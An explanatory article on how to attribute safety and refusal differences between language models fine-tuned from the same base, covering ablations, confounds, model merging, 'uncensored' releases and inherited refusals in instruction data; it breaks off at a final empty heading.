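# Attributing behavioral differences between sibling fine-tunes to safety training

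## What is the effect of safety training when two models share a base?

Developers train a chat assistant in two phases. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had no training as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. Pretraining takes most of the time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), took about 47 days to pretrain and about 9 days to post-train. Many teams therefore take a base model that somebody else has published and post-train it in their own way. Two models post-trained from the same base model are sibling fine-tunes.

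Models fine-tuned from the same base can score very differently on safety tests. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) compared several assistants built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B base model, using the average of six safety benchmarks. Ai2's Tülu 3 scored 88.3, Meta's own Instruct model 76.5, and Hermes 3, from Nous Research, 57.9. This 30-point spread may reflect how much safety training each model received. But Lambert and colleagues also warn that many of the lowest values in their comparison came from models that missed the required answer format or repeated themselves, which has little to do with safety. Before attributing any of the spread to safety training, one needs to know what such training consists of and what "effect" means.

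### From base model to assistant

The Olmo 3 pipeline is a convenient example because Ai2 published all of it. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data on mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 billion tokens that include many long documents. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included some instruction data (example prompts and answers that teach a model to follow requests in general) in midtraining, so even a base model may have seen a fair amount of assistant-like text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) treats the pretraining corpus as a way to shape alignment. But siblings share that corpus, so it cannot by itself explain differences between them.

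Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers to prompts. The safety step is the part of post-training that the developer intends to change how the model handles harmful or sensitive requests. In SFT, it consists of additional examples that pair harmful requests with refusals, or harmless requests that look harmful with helpful answers. Three datasets for safety and non-compliance supply 110,983 (about 12%) of the 939,344 prompts in Tülu 3's SFT mix.

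Next comes preference optimization. Here each prompt has two answers, one marked as better. A developer can fit a reward model, which gives the better answer a higher score, and then use reinforcement learning to push the assistant's scores up, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. PPO is the usual algorithm for that. DPO, the simpler method, skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant π directly so as to increase

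log σ( β log [π(better) / π₀(better)] − β log [π(worse) / π₀(worse)] )

where π(better) is the probability the assistant gives to the better answer, π₀ is the same model before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the starting point holds the model back. In words: make the better answer more likely, relative to the start, than the worse one. A safety step at this stage is a set of pairs in which a refusal beats a harmful answer, or a helpful answer beats a needless refusal.

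Including safety prompts in preference data does not guarantee pairs that contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated candidate answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness. For Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning, Ai2 took the better answer from a large Qwen model and the worse one from a tiny Qwen model. About 6% of those 200,000 prompts concern safety, but the pairs contrast a more capable model with a less capable one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that no source in the preference data for Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 1B carries a safety label, yet some pairs reuse safety prompts from SFT.

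In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a reward model or a program that checks, say, a sum. The safety step is then part of the reward. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so an answer with a severe violation gets no reward however useful it is, and a safe but useless answer gets little. They also changed the SFT examples to match, so their safety step spans both SFT and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning, by contrast, draws on mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category.

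The order of training stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) that open developers release after each stage. Apertus 1.5 8B goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, while one line of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT first. The safety stage therefore can't be identified by its position in the sequence.

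### The effect as a counterfactual

What did the safety step do to a given model? The natural reading is a comparison with a model that does not exist yet: the one the developer would have got from the same recipe without that step. Write the measured behavior, for example the refusal rate (the share of a set of requests that the model declines), as

Y(b, d, s, r, m)

Here b is the base model and d is all the other post-training data. The safety step s is 1 if the recipe includes it and 0 if not. The seed r is the number that fixes random choices in training, such as the order of the data. The measurement setup m covers the test prompts, the grader and the decoding settings, which are the rules for choosing each next token. The effect of the safety step is then

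the average over r of [ Y(b, d, 1, r, m) − Y(b, d, 0, r, m) ]

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of any change to a training recipe in nearly the same way, as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. Averaging matters because a single training run can score well by chance. The overall benchmark average of Lambert and colleagues' 70B SFT model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across three seeds.

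A developer normally trains only one of the two versions, so the outcome for the other remains hypothetical. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about training stages. The direct solution is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component of a recipe and retrains the model. The original and retrained models then form a matched pair, which means they share a base model and a recipe except for one deliberate change. In a matched pair, b, d and m are equal by construction, and only s and the effects of the random seed differ.

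In the definition, s = 0 can stand for either no safety data or a different kind of safety training. Lambert and colleagues removed the safety datasets from the SFT mix, so they compared safety data with none. Yuan and colleagues kept the amount of safety training constant and replaced refusal-based training with their new method, so they compared two kinds of safety training. Both are legitimate matched pairs, but a small difference in the second kind of pair would not mean that safety training has little effect.

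The boundary between d and s also matters, because general instruction data often contains refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety fine-tuning, used Olmo 3's SFT data as its general instruction data after removing every row derived from the safety dataset WildGuardMix and every reply that opened with a refusal. Otherwise, a run with "no safety step" would still have trained on safety examples, and the measured effect of safety training would probably have been too small.

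### Splitting the gap between two siblings

Published sibling models rarely differ only in safety training. Suppose model A had a safety step and model B did not, but they also differ in instruction data, random seed, and testing method. Each of these other differences is a confound if it affects the measured behavior.

Let Ȳ be the average of Y over seeds, and let a model's "luck" be its own score minus the average for its recipe. The gap between A and B is exactly the sum of the four differences below. The values are invented. A refuses 80% of a set of requests and B refuses 30%, so the differences sum to 50 percentage points.

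| What changes, starting from B | Difference | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and decoding settings | Ȳ(b, dB, 0, mA) − Ȳ(b, dB, 0, mB) | +8 |
| Instruction data | Ȳ(b, dA, 0, mA) − Ȳ(b, dB, 0, mA) | +17 |
| Safety step | Ȳ(b, dA, 1, mA) − Ȳ(b, dA, 0, mA) | +23 |
| Seed | luck of A − luck of B | +2 |

Testing B the way A was tested raises its score from 30% to 38%. Retraining it with A's instruction data raises the score to 55%, and adding the safety step raises it to 78%. The remaining 2 points of the 50-point gap are due to chance. Only the 23 points from the safety step are the effect of safety training as defined above, and they make up less than half of the gap. Someone who credited all 50 points to safety training would get the direction of the effect right but overstate its size by about a factor of two. With other numbers, the direction could be wrong too, because the confounds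 can have the opposite effect to the safety step.

The split can also depend on the order of the changes. If the safety step is added to B first, while B still has its own instruction data and test setup, refusals might jump from 30% to 65% (again invented). The safety step then gets 35 points, and the other three changes share the remaining 15. This could easily happen if A's instruction data already contains refusals to many of the same requests, which leaves the safety step fewer to change. Both figures are correct, because the safety step's effect is 23 points with A's data and test setup and 35 points with B's. The 12-point difference is an interaction, and the safety step can interact with the base model in the same way. (For this reason, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models on each of two instruction datasets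 to look for the source of cognitive biases.) A claim that safety training "accounts for" some percentage of a gap therefore needs to include what was held fixed.

The causes of a behavioral difference are harder to separate in real siblings than in A and B. Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think share a 7B base model, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often their final answers gave harmful help. The unsafe rate was 3.9% for Instruct and 7.6% for Think on the benchmark SORRY-Bench, and 9.8% and 15.3% on another benchmark, AILuminate. The paired intervals exclude zero on both, so sampling error in the test is unlikely to explain the gap. Both siblings had safety examples in SFT, so Instruct did not simply get more safety training. Think had almost 90,000 safety prompts, about 4% of its mix, with answers and reasoning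 traces that Ai2 generated with the model DeepSeek R1. The two branches also differ in the rest of their data and in their training objectives. For that reason Latif and colleagues decline to attribute the gap to reasoning training alone, and it would be just as hard to attribute it to safety training alone.

The size of this gap also depends on m. On Ai2's own safety average, where higher is better, Ettinger and colleagues report 87.6 for Instruct and 70.7 for Think, a gap of nearly 17 points. The gaps in the two unsafe rates are roughly 4 and 6 points. These figures do not contradict each other, because the scales are not interchangeable, but they show that there is no single "safety gap" to divide up until a test is chosen.

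### All of post-training, one stage, or the safety step

People often say "safety training made the model refuse" when their evidence is about something broader. The claim involves three questions, and each needs its own comparison.

Comparing the base model with the finished model on the same test measures the effect of all of post-training. Latif and colleagues found that the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% for the Olmo 3 base model to 3.9% for the finished Instruct model. This large drop is the combined effect of general instruction data, preference pairs, reinforcement learning and safety examples.

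The effect of a training stage is usually measured by comparing the checkpoints before and after it. Tülu 3 8B had a safety average of 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 at the end of training, so by this measure DPO lowered the average by about 6 points. Zhang and colleagues instead define a stage's effect as the difference between the finished model and the model that would have resulted from skipping that stage but keeping the later ones. The two measures can disagree when a later stage undoes or amplifies the effect of an earlier one. Ettinger and colleagues ran something close to both comparisons for Olmo 3 Think 7B, though on ten capability benchmarks and not on safety. DPO raised the average from 70.1 to 72.7, a gain of 2.6 points. After reinforcement learning, the version with DPO scored 74.1 and the version without it scored 71.9, a gain of 2.2 points. These are single runs,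 and the two versions used separately filtered reinforcement-learning prompts, so the 0.4-point difference between the estimates means little. The difference may be much larger for refusals, which later training can weaken.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the safety step, because a training stage usually mixes safety data with a lot of other data. Isolating it requires a matched pair of models, one trained with the safety step and one without. Lambert and colleagues made such a pair for Tülu 3 8B at the SFT stage. Including the safety datasets raised the safety average by about 18 points, from 74.7 to 93.1, while most other skills stayed about the same. The ablation stops at SFT, so it doesn't show how much of that gain survives DPO and reinforcement learning. Even without any dedicated safety datasets, the model scored within a point of Meta's finished Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which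 got 75.2 on the same six benchmarks.

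## Do we know how each sibling was trained?

We can credit a difference to safety training only if we know that one model went through a particular training step and the other did not. For many published models, this is only an assumption. Developers often describe their methods briefly or late, and other people modify models and republish them under new names. In 2022, much of the AI safety community was wrong for months about how one of OpenAI's most widely used models had been trained.

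### The text-davinci-002 case

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* introduced InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions better than GPT-3. The core technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which OpenAI fitted a reward model to labelers' rankings of model outputs, then used PPO to train the models against it. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the versions available to customers used a "similar but slightly different training method", which it did not describe. Many readers assumed that text-davinci-002, one of these customer versions, was an RLHF model.

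In November 2022, a researcher writing as janus, then at the AI company Conjecture, published a post about text-davinci-002 titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", which is now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The term here means a drastic bias toward particular outputs. Janus compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. Text-davinci-002 gave almost the same noncommittal answer every time to the question "are bugs real?", often with more than 99% of its probability on a single next token. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Janus sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense, so a decoding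 setting could not easily explain the effect.

RLHF was a plausible explanation for text-davinci-002's odd behavior. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the variety of the text it predicts, while reinforcement learning rewards it for finding high-scoring answers and can push most of the probability onto a few of them. Janus talked to dozens of people over several months about the odd behavior "due to RLHF", and nobody objected. Then several credible sources told janus that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. Janus changed the original post's title and announced the correction in a second post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. In it, janus admits to possibly having mistaken a lack of contradiction for confirmation.

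OpenAI later documented the method, which it called FeedME, in an index of its models. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, from the data-labeling company Scale AI, gives the same account and contrasts FeedME with the training of the next model, text-davinci-003, which used PPO against a reward model.

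The new model made a better test possible. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post from Conjecture, reports that text-davinci-003 does not collapse to 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's outputs were not consistently more varied than those of the two fine-tuned models. Another of janus's examples was a story about a lawyer for a Google chatbot, which kept ending with the narrator walking out. In the follow-up, the base model, davinci, produced that ending in six of ten continuations (at a low temperature of 0.3), so fine-tuning may have had little to do with it.

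Commenters then found that the base model of both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 was code-davinci-002, not davinci. The follow-up had first used davinci, and correcting this weakened one of its more striking results, a prompt on which the base model was the least varied of the three. The same mistake affects janus's original comparison of davinci with text-davinci-002. The two models had different pretraining, which could explain some of the difference between them.

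The follow-up doesn't rule out that RLHF can narrow a model's output. Gwern, a writer who had spent hours generating poetry with both models, replied that text-davinci-003 was far narrower than text-davinci-002. Gwern added that the variety of the next token is a poor measure of the variety of whole texts. A model can word each sentence in many ways and still end every story at a wedding party, as one OpenAI model reportedly did after being trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment.

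There is also a way in which RLHF could have caused the behavior of text-davinci-002 after all. A commenter on the correction had asked Jan Leike, one of the two authors of OpenAI's announcement, which models wrote the highly rated samples. Leike answered that they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. If one of those earlier models had gone through RLHF and already had the same narrow habits, then fine-tuning on its samples would have copied them. The follow-up counters that text-davinci-003 shows no such collapse, which suggests that samples from RLHF models are not the source. But this counterargument is weak, because text-davinci-003 came later and so can't have written the samples, and an earlier RLHF model may have behaved differently. Leike also did not specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. (Refusals can spread in the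 same way, through instruction data that a safety-trained model wrote.)

The original claim was right that text-davinci-002 gave repetitive, overconfident answers, but wrong that OpenAI trained it with RLHF and that this made it repetitive. An indirect effect of RLHF through copied samples is possible but untested. Later studies that measured output diversity at each training stage are much better evidence on the separate question of whether RLHF tends to narrow a model's outputs. The original comparison can no longer be rerun because OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 in January 2024.

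Part of the trouble was that people define "RLHF" differently. Some use it only for reinforcement learning against a reward model, while others include any training that selects outputs by human ratings, which would cover FeedME. So two people can agree on every fact about text-davinci-002 and still disagree about whether it is an RLHF model. Describing the data and the training objective avoids this problem. Even if OpenAI had used RLHF on text-davinci-002, the training might not have been for safety, since the ratings could have rewarded mostly helpfulness or style.

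### Merged models

With text-davinci-002, there was at least a single training history to find out. A merge has several. It is a model that somebody made by combining the weights of existing models, without further training. In the simplest case, one takes two fine-tunes A and B of the same base model and averages each weight:

θ(merge) = (1 − λ) θ(A) + λ θ(B)

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model, and λ is B's share, so λ = 0.5 gives the plain average. The other common approach starts from the difference between a fine-tune and its base, which researchers call a task vector, and adds one or more such differences to the base:

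τ(A) = θ(A) − θ(base)

θ(merge) = θ(base) + λ(A) τ(A) + λ(B) τ(B)

For example, suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in A and 0.48 in B. The differences are +0.06 and −0.02. Adding both to the base weight gives 0.54. Adding half of each gives 0.52, which is also the average of A and B. A real merge does this for billions of weights, and many methods adjust the differences first. TIES, for instance, drops small changes and resolves conflicts where A and B move a weight in opposite directions, while DARE deletes changes at random and scales up the rest.

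Suppose A had a safety step and B did not. The average then contains half of every change that fine-tuning made to A, including the effects of its instruction data and random seed, and half of every change that fine-tuning made to B. We can't classify the merge as having or lacking the safety step, because s is neither 0 nor 1. Retraining A without its safety step and repeating the merge would be a proper experiment, but the result would hold only for that partner B and those values of λ.

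Adding weight differences also doesn't simply add their effects on behavior. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, tested this by fine-tuning copies of a base model on separate tasks and adding the weight differences. For each prompt, they predicted the merged model's output by assuming that the two effects add up. They then measured how far the real output was from the prediction, as a share of how far the merge had moved from the base. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this departure was larger when they combined code with safety training than when they combined code with math, by about 6 percentage points on code prompts and 7.6 on general instructions, but only 0.1 on math prompts. In the terms of the previous section, the safety component interacts with the other component, and someone who tests only on math would miss it.

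Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, measured how this can affect refusals. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT, a small, already post-trained Google model, into two parent models. One parent was trained on about 9,000 examples to grade how harmful a medical prompt is. The other was trained to refuse harmful prompts in adversarial wording, first on about 262,000 examples and in a second run on 9,000. The table gives the percentage of adversarial harmful prompts each model refused. All merges weight the two parents equally.

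| Model | Refusal parent trained on 262,000 examples | Refusal parent trained on 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Refusal parent | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| Plain average | 81.1 | 58.8 |
| Average along an arc (SLERP) | 81.2 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| DARE combined with TIES | 85.3 | 29.2 |

The plain average in the first run refused 81% of the prompts, whereas averaging its parents' refusal rates would give about 44%. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weight changes, which were four to five times larger per layer in the refusal parent. In the second run, which used equal amounts of data, four merges of the same two parents had refusal rates from 29% to 69%. The lowest was about the same as the rate of the model both parents started from (28.7%), even though one parent refused 77%. So one can't infer a merge's refusal rate from its parents'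 rates or from the nominal shares in the recipe.

The table is limited evidence of how often each model helps with harmful requests. The grading parent had learned to output a harm level, so its 0.8% refusal rate does not mean it answered the other 99.2% of requests. The merges lost most of that grading skill, with accuracy falling from 77.0% in the parent to at most 12.9% in the first run's merges. These merges' high refusal rate was also partly indiscriminate, as they refused between 19% and 27% of harmless prompts.

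Merging even a harmless skill into a model can raise or lower its safety scores, depending on the model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges by combining three finished assistants with either a math fine-tune or an "uncensored" one. They gave each merge 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two graders agreed. Adding the math fine-tune lowered the rate of harmful answers from 20% to as little as 9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 17% to as little as 7% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Mistral 7B, which started at 48%, adding either fine-tune raised the rate to between 51% and 65%.

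The merged Qwen and Llama models had received no additional safety training, although their scores alone might suggest they had. They probably weren't safer either. Ma and colleagues inspected the answers and found that most of the improvement came from how the graders scored requests for copyrighted text. The four merging methods agreed to within 3.5 percentage points here, perhaps because each merge added only one ingredient, so no second set of changes competed with it.

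Merging an assistant with its own base model involves no other fine-tune, but it still doesn't isolate safety training. The merge weight λ scales down all of post-training at once, so a model with half the weight change also has half the change from instruction data. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports merges of this kind for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in a sweep from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share rose, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell and settled near the base model's own level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved.

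A merged model needs its own safety tests. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) recommends checking safety at different levels of capability as well as on average, because a merge may be safe at some levels and not at others.

### Why an "uncensored" release is a poor control

Most "uncensored" models went through the developer's safety training and then through further training or editing meant to remove its effects, so they don't show what the assistant would be like if it had never had safety training. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) defines an uncensored model as one whose safety behavior somebody has intentionally modified. It found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights.

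The gap between the original assistant and such a release therefore measures the effect of the later step. It would equal the effect of safety training only if the later step undid the safety training exactly and changed nothing else. Ma and colleagues tested two uncensored models from different makers as possible ingredients for Qwen2.5 7B merges. One gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests and the other to 21%, compared with 20% for the Qwen assistant. If each release counted as "Qwen without safety training", the estimated reduction in harmful answers from safety training would be 43 percentage points using the first as the control and 1 point using the second.

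The data behind these releases also differ. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, divides the datasets into those with ethics-related content removed and those that contain harmful content. Training on harmful content is something like a safety step in reverse, and the resulting model may comply with more requests than one that never had any safety training. Using it as the control would therefore exaggerate the effect of safety training. Tülu 3 kept most of its safety score even when trained without its safety datasets, which suggests that a model with no dedicated safety step can be quite different from an uncensored one.

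Some releases come closer to a real control because their makers fine-tuned the pretrained base model on instruction data without refusals, which produces a sibling with no dedicated safety training. But the sibling's instruction data and the rest of its training will usually differ from those of the developer's own assistant, so the comparison has much the same confounds as the one between models A and B in the previous section.

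10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored models, an average of 2.4 for each original. Compression stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on ordinary computers, and this can slightly change its outputs. A comparison between a full-precision assistant and a compressed uncensored copy therefore also includes the effect of compression. Several copies of one original aren't independent evidence, even if they have different names and publishers.

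### Facts to establish before a comparison

Most of the mistakes above come from not knowing some fact about a model's training history. The table lists the most important facts for each of the two models.

| Fact | Where to look | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact starting weights, and whether they were a pretrained base or a finished assistant | Parent model on the model page; technical report | Comparing text-davinci-002 with davinci |
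| Training method of the version under test | Technical report, footnotes, model index | Crediting RLHF for a model that had supervised fine-tuning |
| Who or what wrote the training answers | Dataset pages; the report's account of data generation | Crediting a stage for behavior it copied from another model |
| Safety examples and refusals at every stage | The published datasets themselves | Treating a model as free of safety training when its general data contain refusals |
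| Later merging, editing or compression | Release notes; merge settings; the weights | Treating an uncensored release as a model without a safety step |
| Exact version and date of the test | Model identifier; the provider's notices | Comparing two different models under one name |

A model page may use the word "base" for an assistant that has already had post-training. Both Ma and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues use it this way, because in merging, the base is whatever model the differences are added to. Two models with the same listed base can therefore share a developer's safety training, in which case a difference between them is not evidence of whether that training worked.

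Model pages are also incomplete. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, their metadata may name the training datasets, but publishers don't have to list them. 10a Labs could not identify the base model for 777 of the 12,360 repositories in its collection, about 6%. When the weights are public, one can subtract the stated parent's weights from the model's own. If the difference is zero everywhere, the release is a copy. Otherwise, somebody changed the model, but the difference doesn't show which data they used or why.

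Models behind an API are harder to check because the provider can change which model a name refers to. On the day OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002, it began redirecting requests for "davinci" to a newer model called davinci-002, so anyone who reran an old script that called "davinci" after that date would have got answers from different weights. With open releases such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, which include published data and intermediate checkpoints, a reader can fill in nearly every row of the table. For most commercial assistants several rows stay blank, so a test can show that two models behave differently but not that safety training is the reason.

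## How does ordinary instruction data change safety behavior?

General instruction data can make a model refuse more or less often. Two developers can therefore document their training completely and still miss a reason why their models refuse at different rates, because neither considers this data to be safety data.

SFT makes the answers in a dataset more likely, and that includes any refusals among them. Suppose a dataset has many requests of one kind, such as questions about medication, and a share q of the answers are refusals. If the model refuses such requests with probability p, its average loss on the choice between refusing and answering is

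−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so training pulls the model's refusal rate toward the rate in the data. Suppose q is 25%. A base model that starts at 5% will refuse more, and a safety-trained assistant that starts at 60% will refuse less. The formula only covers requests like those in the data. The effect on other requests depends on how the model generalizes and has to be found by experiment.

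### Refusals copied from another assistant

Many instruction datasets consist of answers from an existing assistant. For example, university researchers built Vicuna, an open chatbot released in 2023, by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Where ChatGPT had refused a request in these conversations, Vicuna was trained to imitate the refusal. OpenAI's safety training could therefore raise Vicuna's refusal rate even if Vicuna's own developers took no safety steps.

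Public instruction and preference datasets contain many refusals, and *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) labels more than 8,600 of them. The paper distinguishes requests that an assistant should not fulfill, for example because they are illegal or invade someone's privacy, from requests that the assistant cannot fulfill because it lacks a skill, some information or the ability to produce an image. Refusals of the second kind have little to do with safety. But if a grader counts every refusal, a model that has learned to say "I can't do that" for either reason will look more cautious than its sibling.

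The effect of such data is best documented for WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 base models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 base models (4 and 8 billion) on the English part of WildChat. They separately fine-tuned the same base models on Alpaca, a dataset of everyday tasks that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written examples. Both datasets were created to improve instruction following, with no particular values in mind.

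To see which values the models picked up anyway, Bhatia and colleagues built a test of 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They started with prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset, then used GPT-4o to rephrase them as questions and filter out those that didn't involve a disagreement about values.

Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Bhatia and colleagues recorded the probability GPT-4o assigned to each label, so an ambiguous answer could count as 0.6 neutral and 0.4 support. They averaged these values over the five answers and then over the 50 questions, which gives three numbers per topic that add up to 1. Two authors checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them. A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro,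 chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

Training the 3B Llama on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. On the other topics too, models trained on WildChat were more neutral and those trained on Alpaca were more supportive.

The datasets themselves have the same slant. Bhatia and colleagues retrieved the training examples most similar to their test questions and found that 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined more closely, 62% read like refusals and 38% were balanced discussion. If that sample is representative, about 45% of WildChat's examples on these topics are refusal-style responses from GPT-3.5, which the new models copied.

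WildChat and Alpaca also differ in size, with 255,751 and 46,801 training examples, but this is unlikely to explain the result. The 3B Llama was already close to its most neutral after 9% of its WildChat training, or roughly 500 steps, while the Alpaca models trained for about 1,100 steps without a similar change. The difference in prompts is a better alternative explanation. Alpaca consists mostly of tasks that give an assistant little reason to refuse, whereas WildChat users asked about whatever they liked. Separating the effect of the prompts from that of the answers would require training on WildChat's prompts with answers from a less reticent model.

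Knowing that an RLHF-trained model wrote the answers is also not enough, because the data has to contain refusals. Text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's answers, was trained with RLHF, yet fine-tuning on Alpaca didn't make models neutral.

*Value Drifts* doesn't show how many points inherited refusals add on a safety benchmark, because a neutral answer about immigration differs from a refusal to help with a crime. Inherited refusals may be one reason Tülu 3 kept most of its safety score when Ai2 left out the dedicated safety datasets.

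### Why standard preference data changed little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. They report minimal or no change in stance. For UltraFeedback, nearly all the shifts they list on three topics are 0.20 or smaller, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, which is more than minimal.

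Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Preference training rewards whatever distinguishes the two answers, so pairs that agree on immigration do little to change the model's position on it. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained on these pairs with the supportive answer marked as preferred. The table compares the resulting change in support with the change from training on UltraFeedback.

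| Method | Immigration, UltraFeedback | Immigration, contrasting pairs | Climate action, UltraFeedback | Climate action, contrasting pairs | Abortion, UltraFeedback | Abortion, contrasting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.07 | +0.84 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.27 | +0.24 | +0.11 | +0.43 |

The explanation works very well for DPO. For SimPO, contrasting pairs made a clear difference only on abortion, and for PPO they didn't increase the change on any of the three topics. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they found larger shifts when they weakened that penalty. But they ran DPO at 20 times the learning rate of the other two methods, and a higher learning rate makes each training step move the weights further. So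 the table doesn't show that DPO is inherently better at changing a model's values.

The same reasoning should apply to refusals. If few preference pairs contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, most of the difference in refusals between siblings with different preference stages may come from their earlier instruction data.

### Harmless data can increase compliance

Instruction data with no refusals and no harmful content can make a model less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3 on two general-purpose instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They used versions without safety-related questions and cut Alpaca to the size of Dolly, 14,624 examples. For each of the four combinations of model and dataset, they trained with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five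 passes through the data, for a total of 100 checkpoints. A control experiment added another 50.

Fraser and colleagues gave the models the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, ten for each of 44 categories of risk. A grading model classified each answer by whether it substantially helped with the request. In all four combinations, fine-tuned models fulfilled many more requests than the model they started from, and the rate held steady or rose with further passes through the data. The rate also varied with the seed. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another fulfilled 82%.

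The change in safety behavior could come from the content of the data or from fine-tuning itself. Fraser and colleagues loaded the models at reduced precision (4 bits per weight) and used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Either could alter a model's behavior regardless of the data. As a control, they kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama 3.2 1B, then fine-tuned that same model on them, again with five seeds.

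There is a mathematical reason why this is a good control. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to some question. SFT on y moves the weights in the direction ∇ log π(y), the direction that makes y more likely. If the answers are random samples from the model itself, the average direction is

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

When a model trains on its own samples, the updates from all possible answers cancel out on average, because the answers' probabilities always add up to 1. The model still drifts somewhat in real runs, because they use a limited number of samples and repeat them. The control measures this drift, together with any effect of LoRA and reduced precision.

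Models trained on their own answers fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than models trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, they were slightly safer than the starting model after one pass through the data and slightly less safe after more. Most of the increase in compliance with unsafe requests therefore came from the datasets' answers. This control can't separate the effect of the answers' content from that of their style. Fraser and colleagues point to earlier work in which harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats reduced safety the most, so format could explain much of the increase. They ran the control only for Llama.

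### Did the starting models have safety training to lose?

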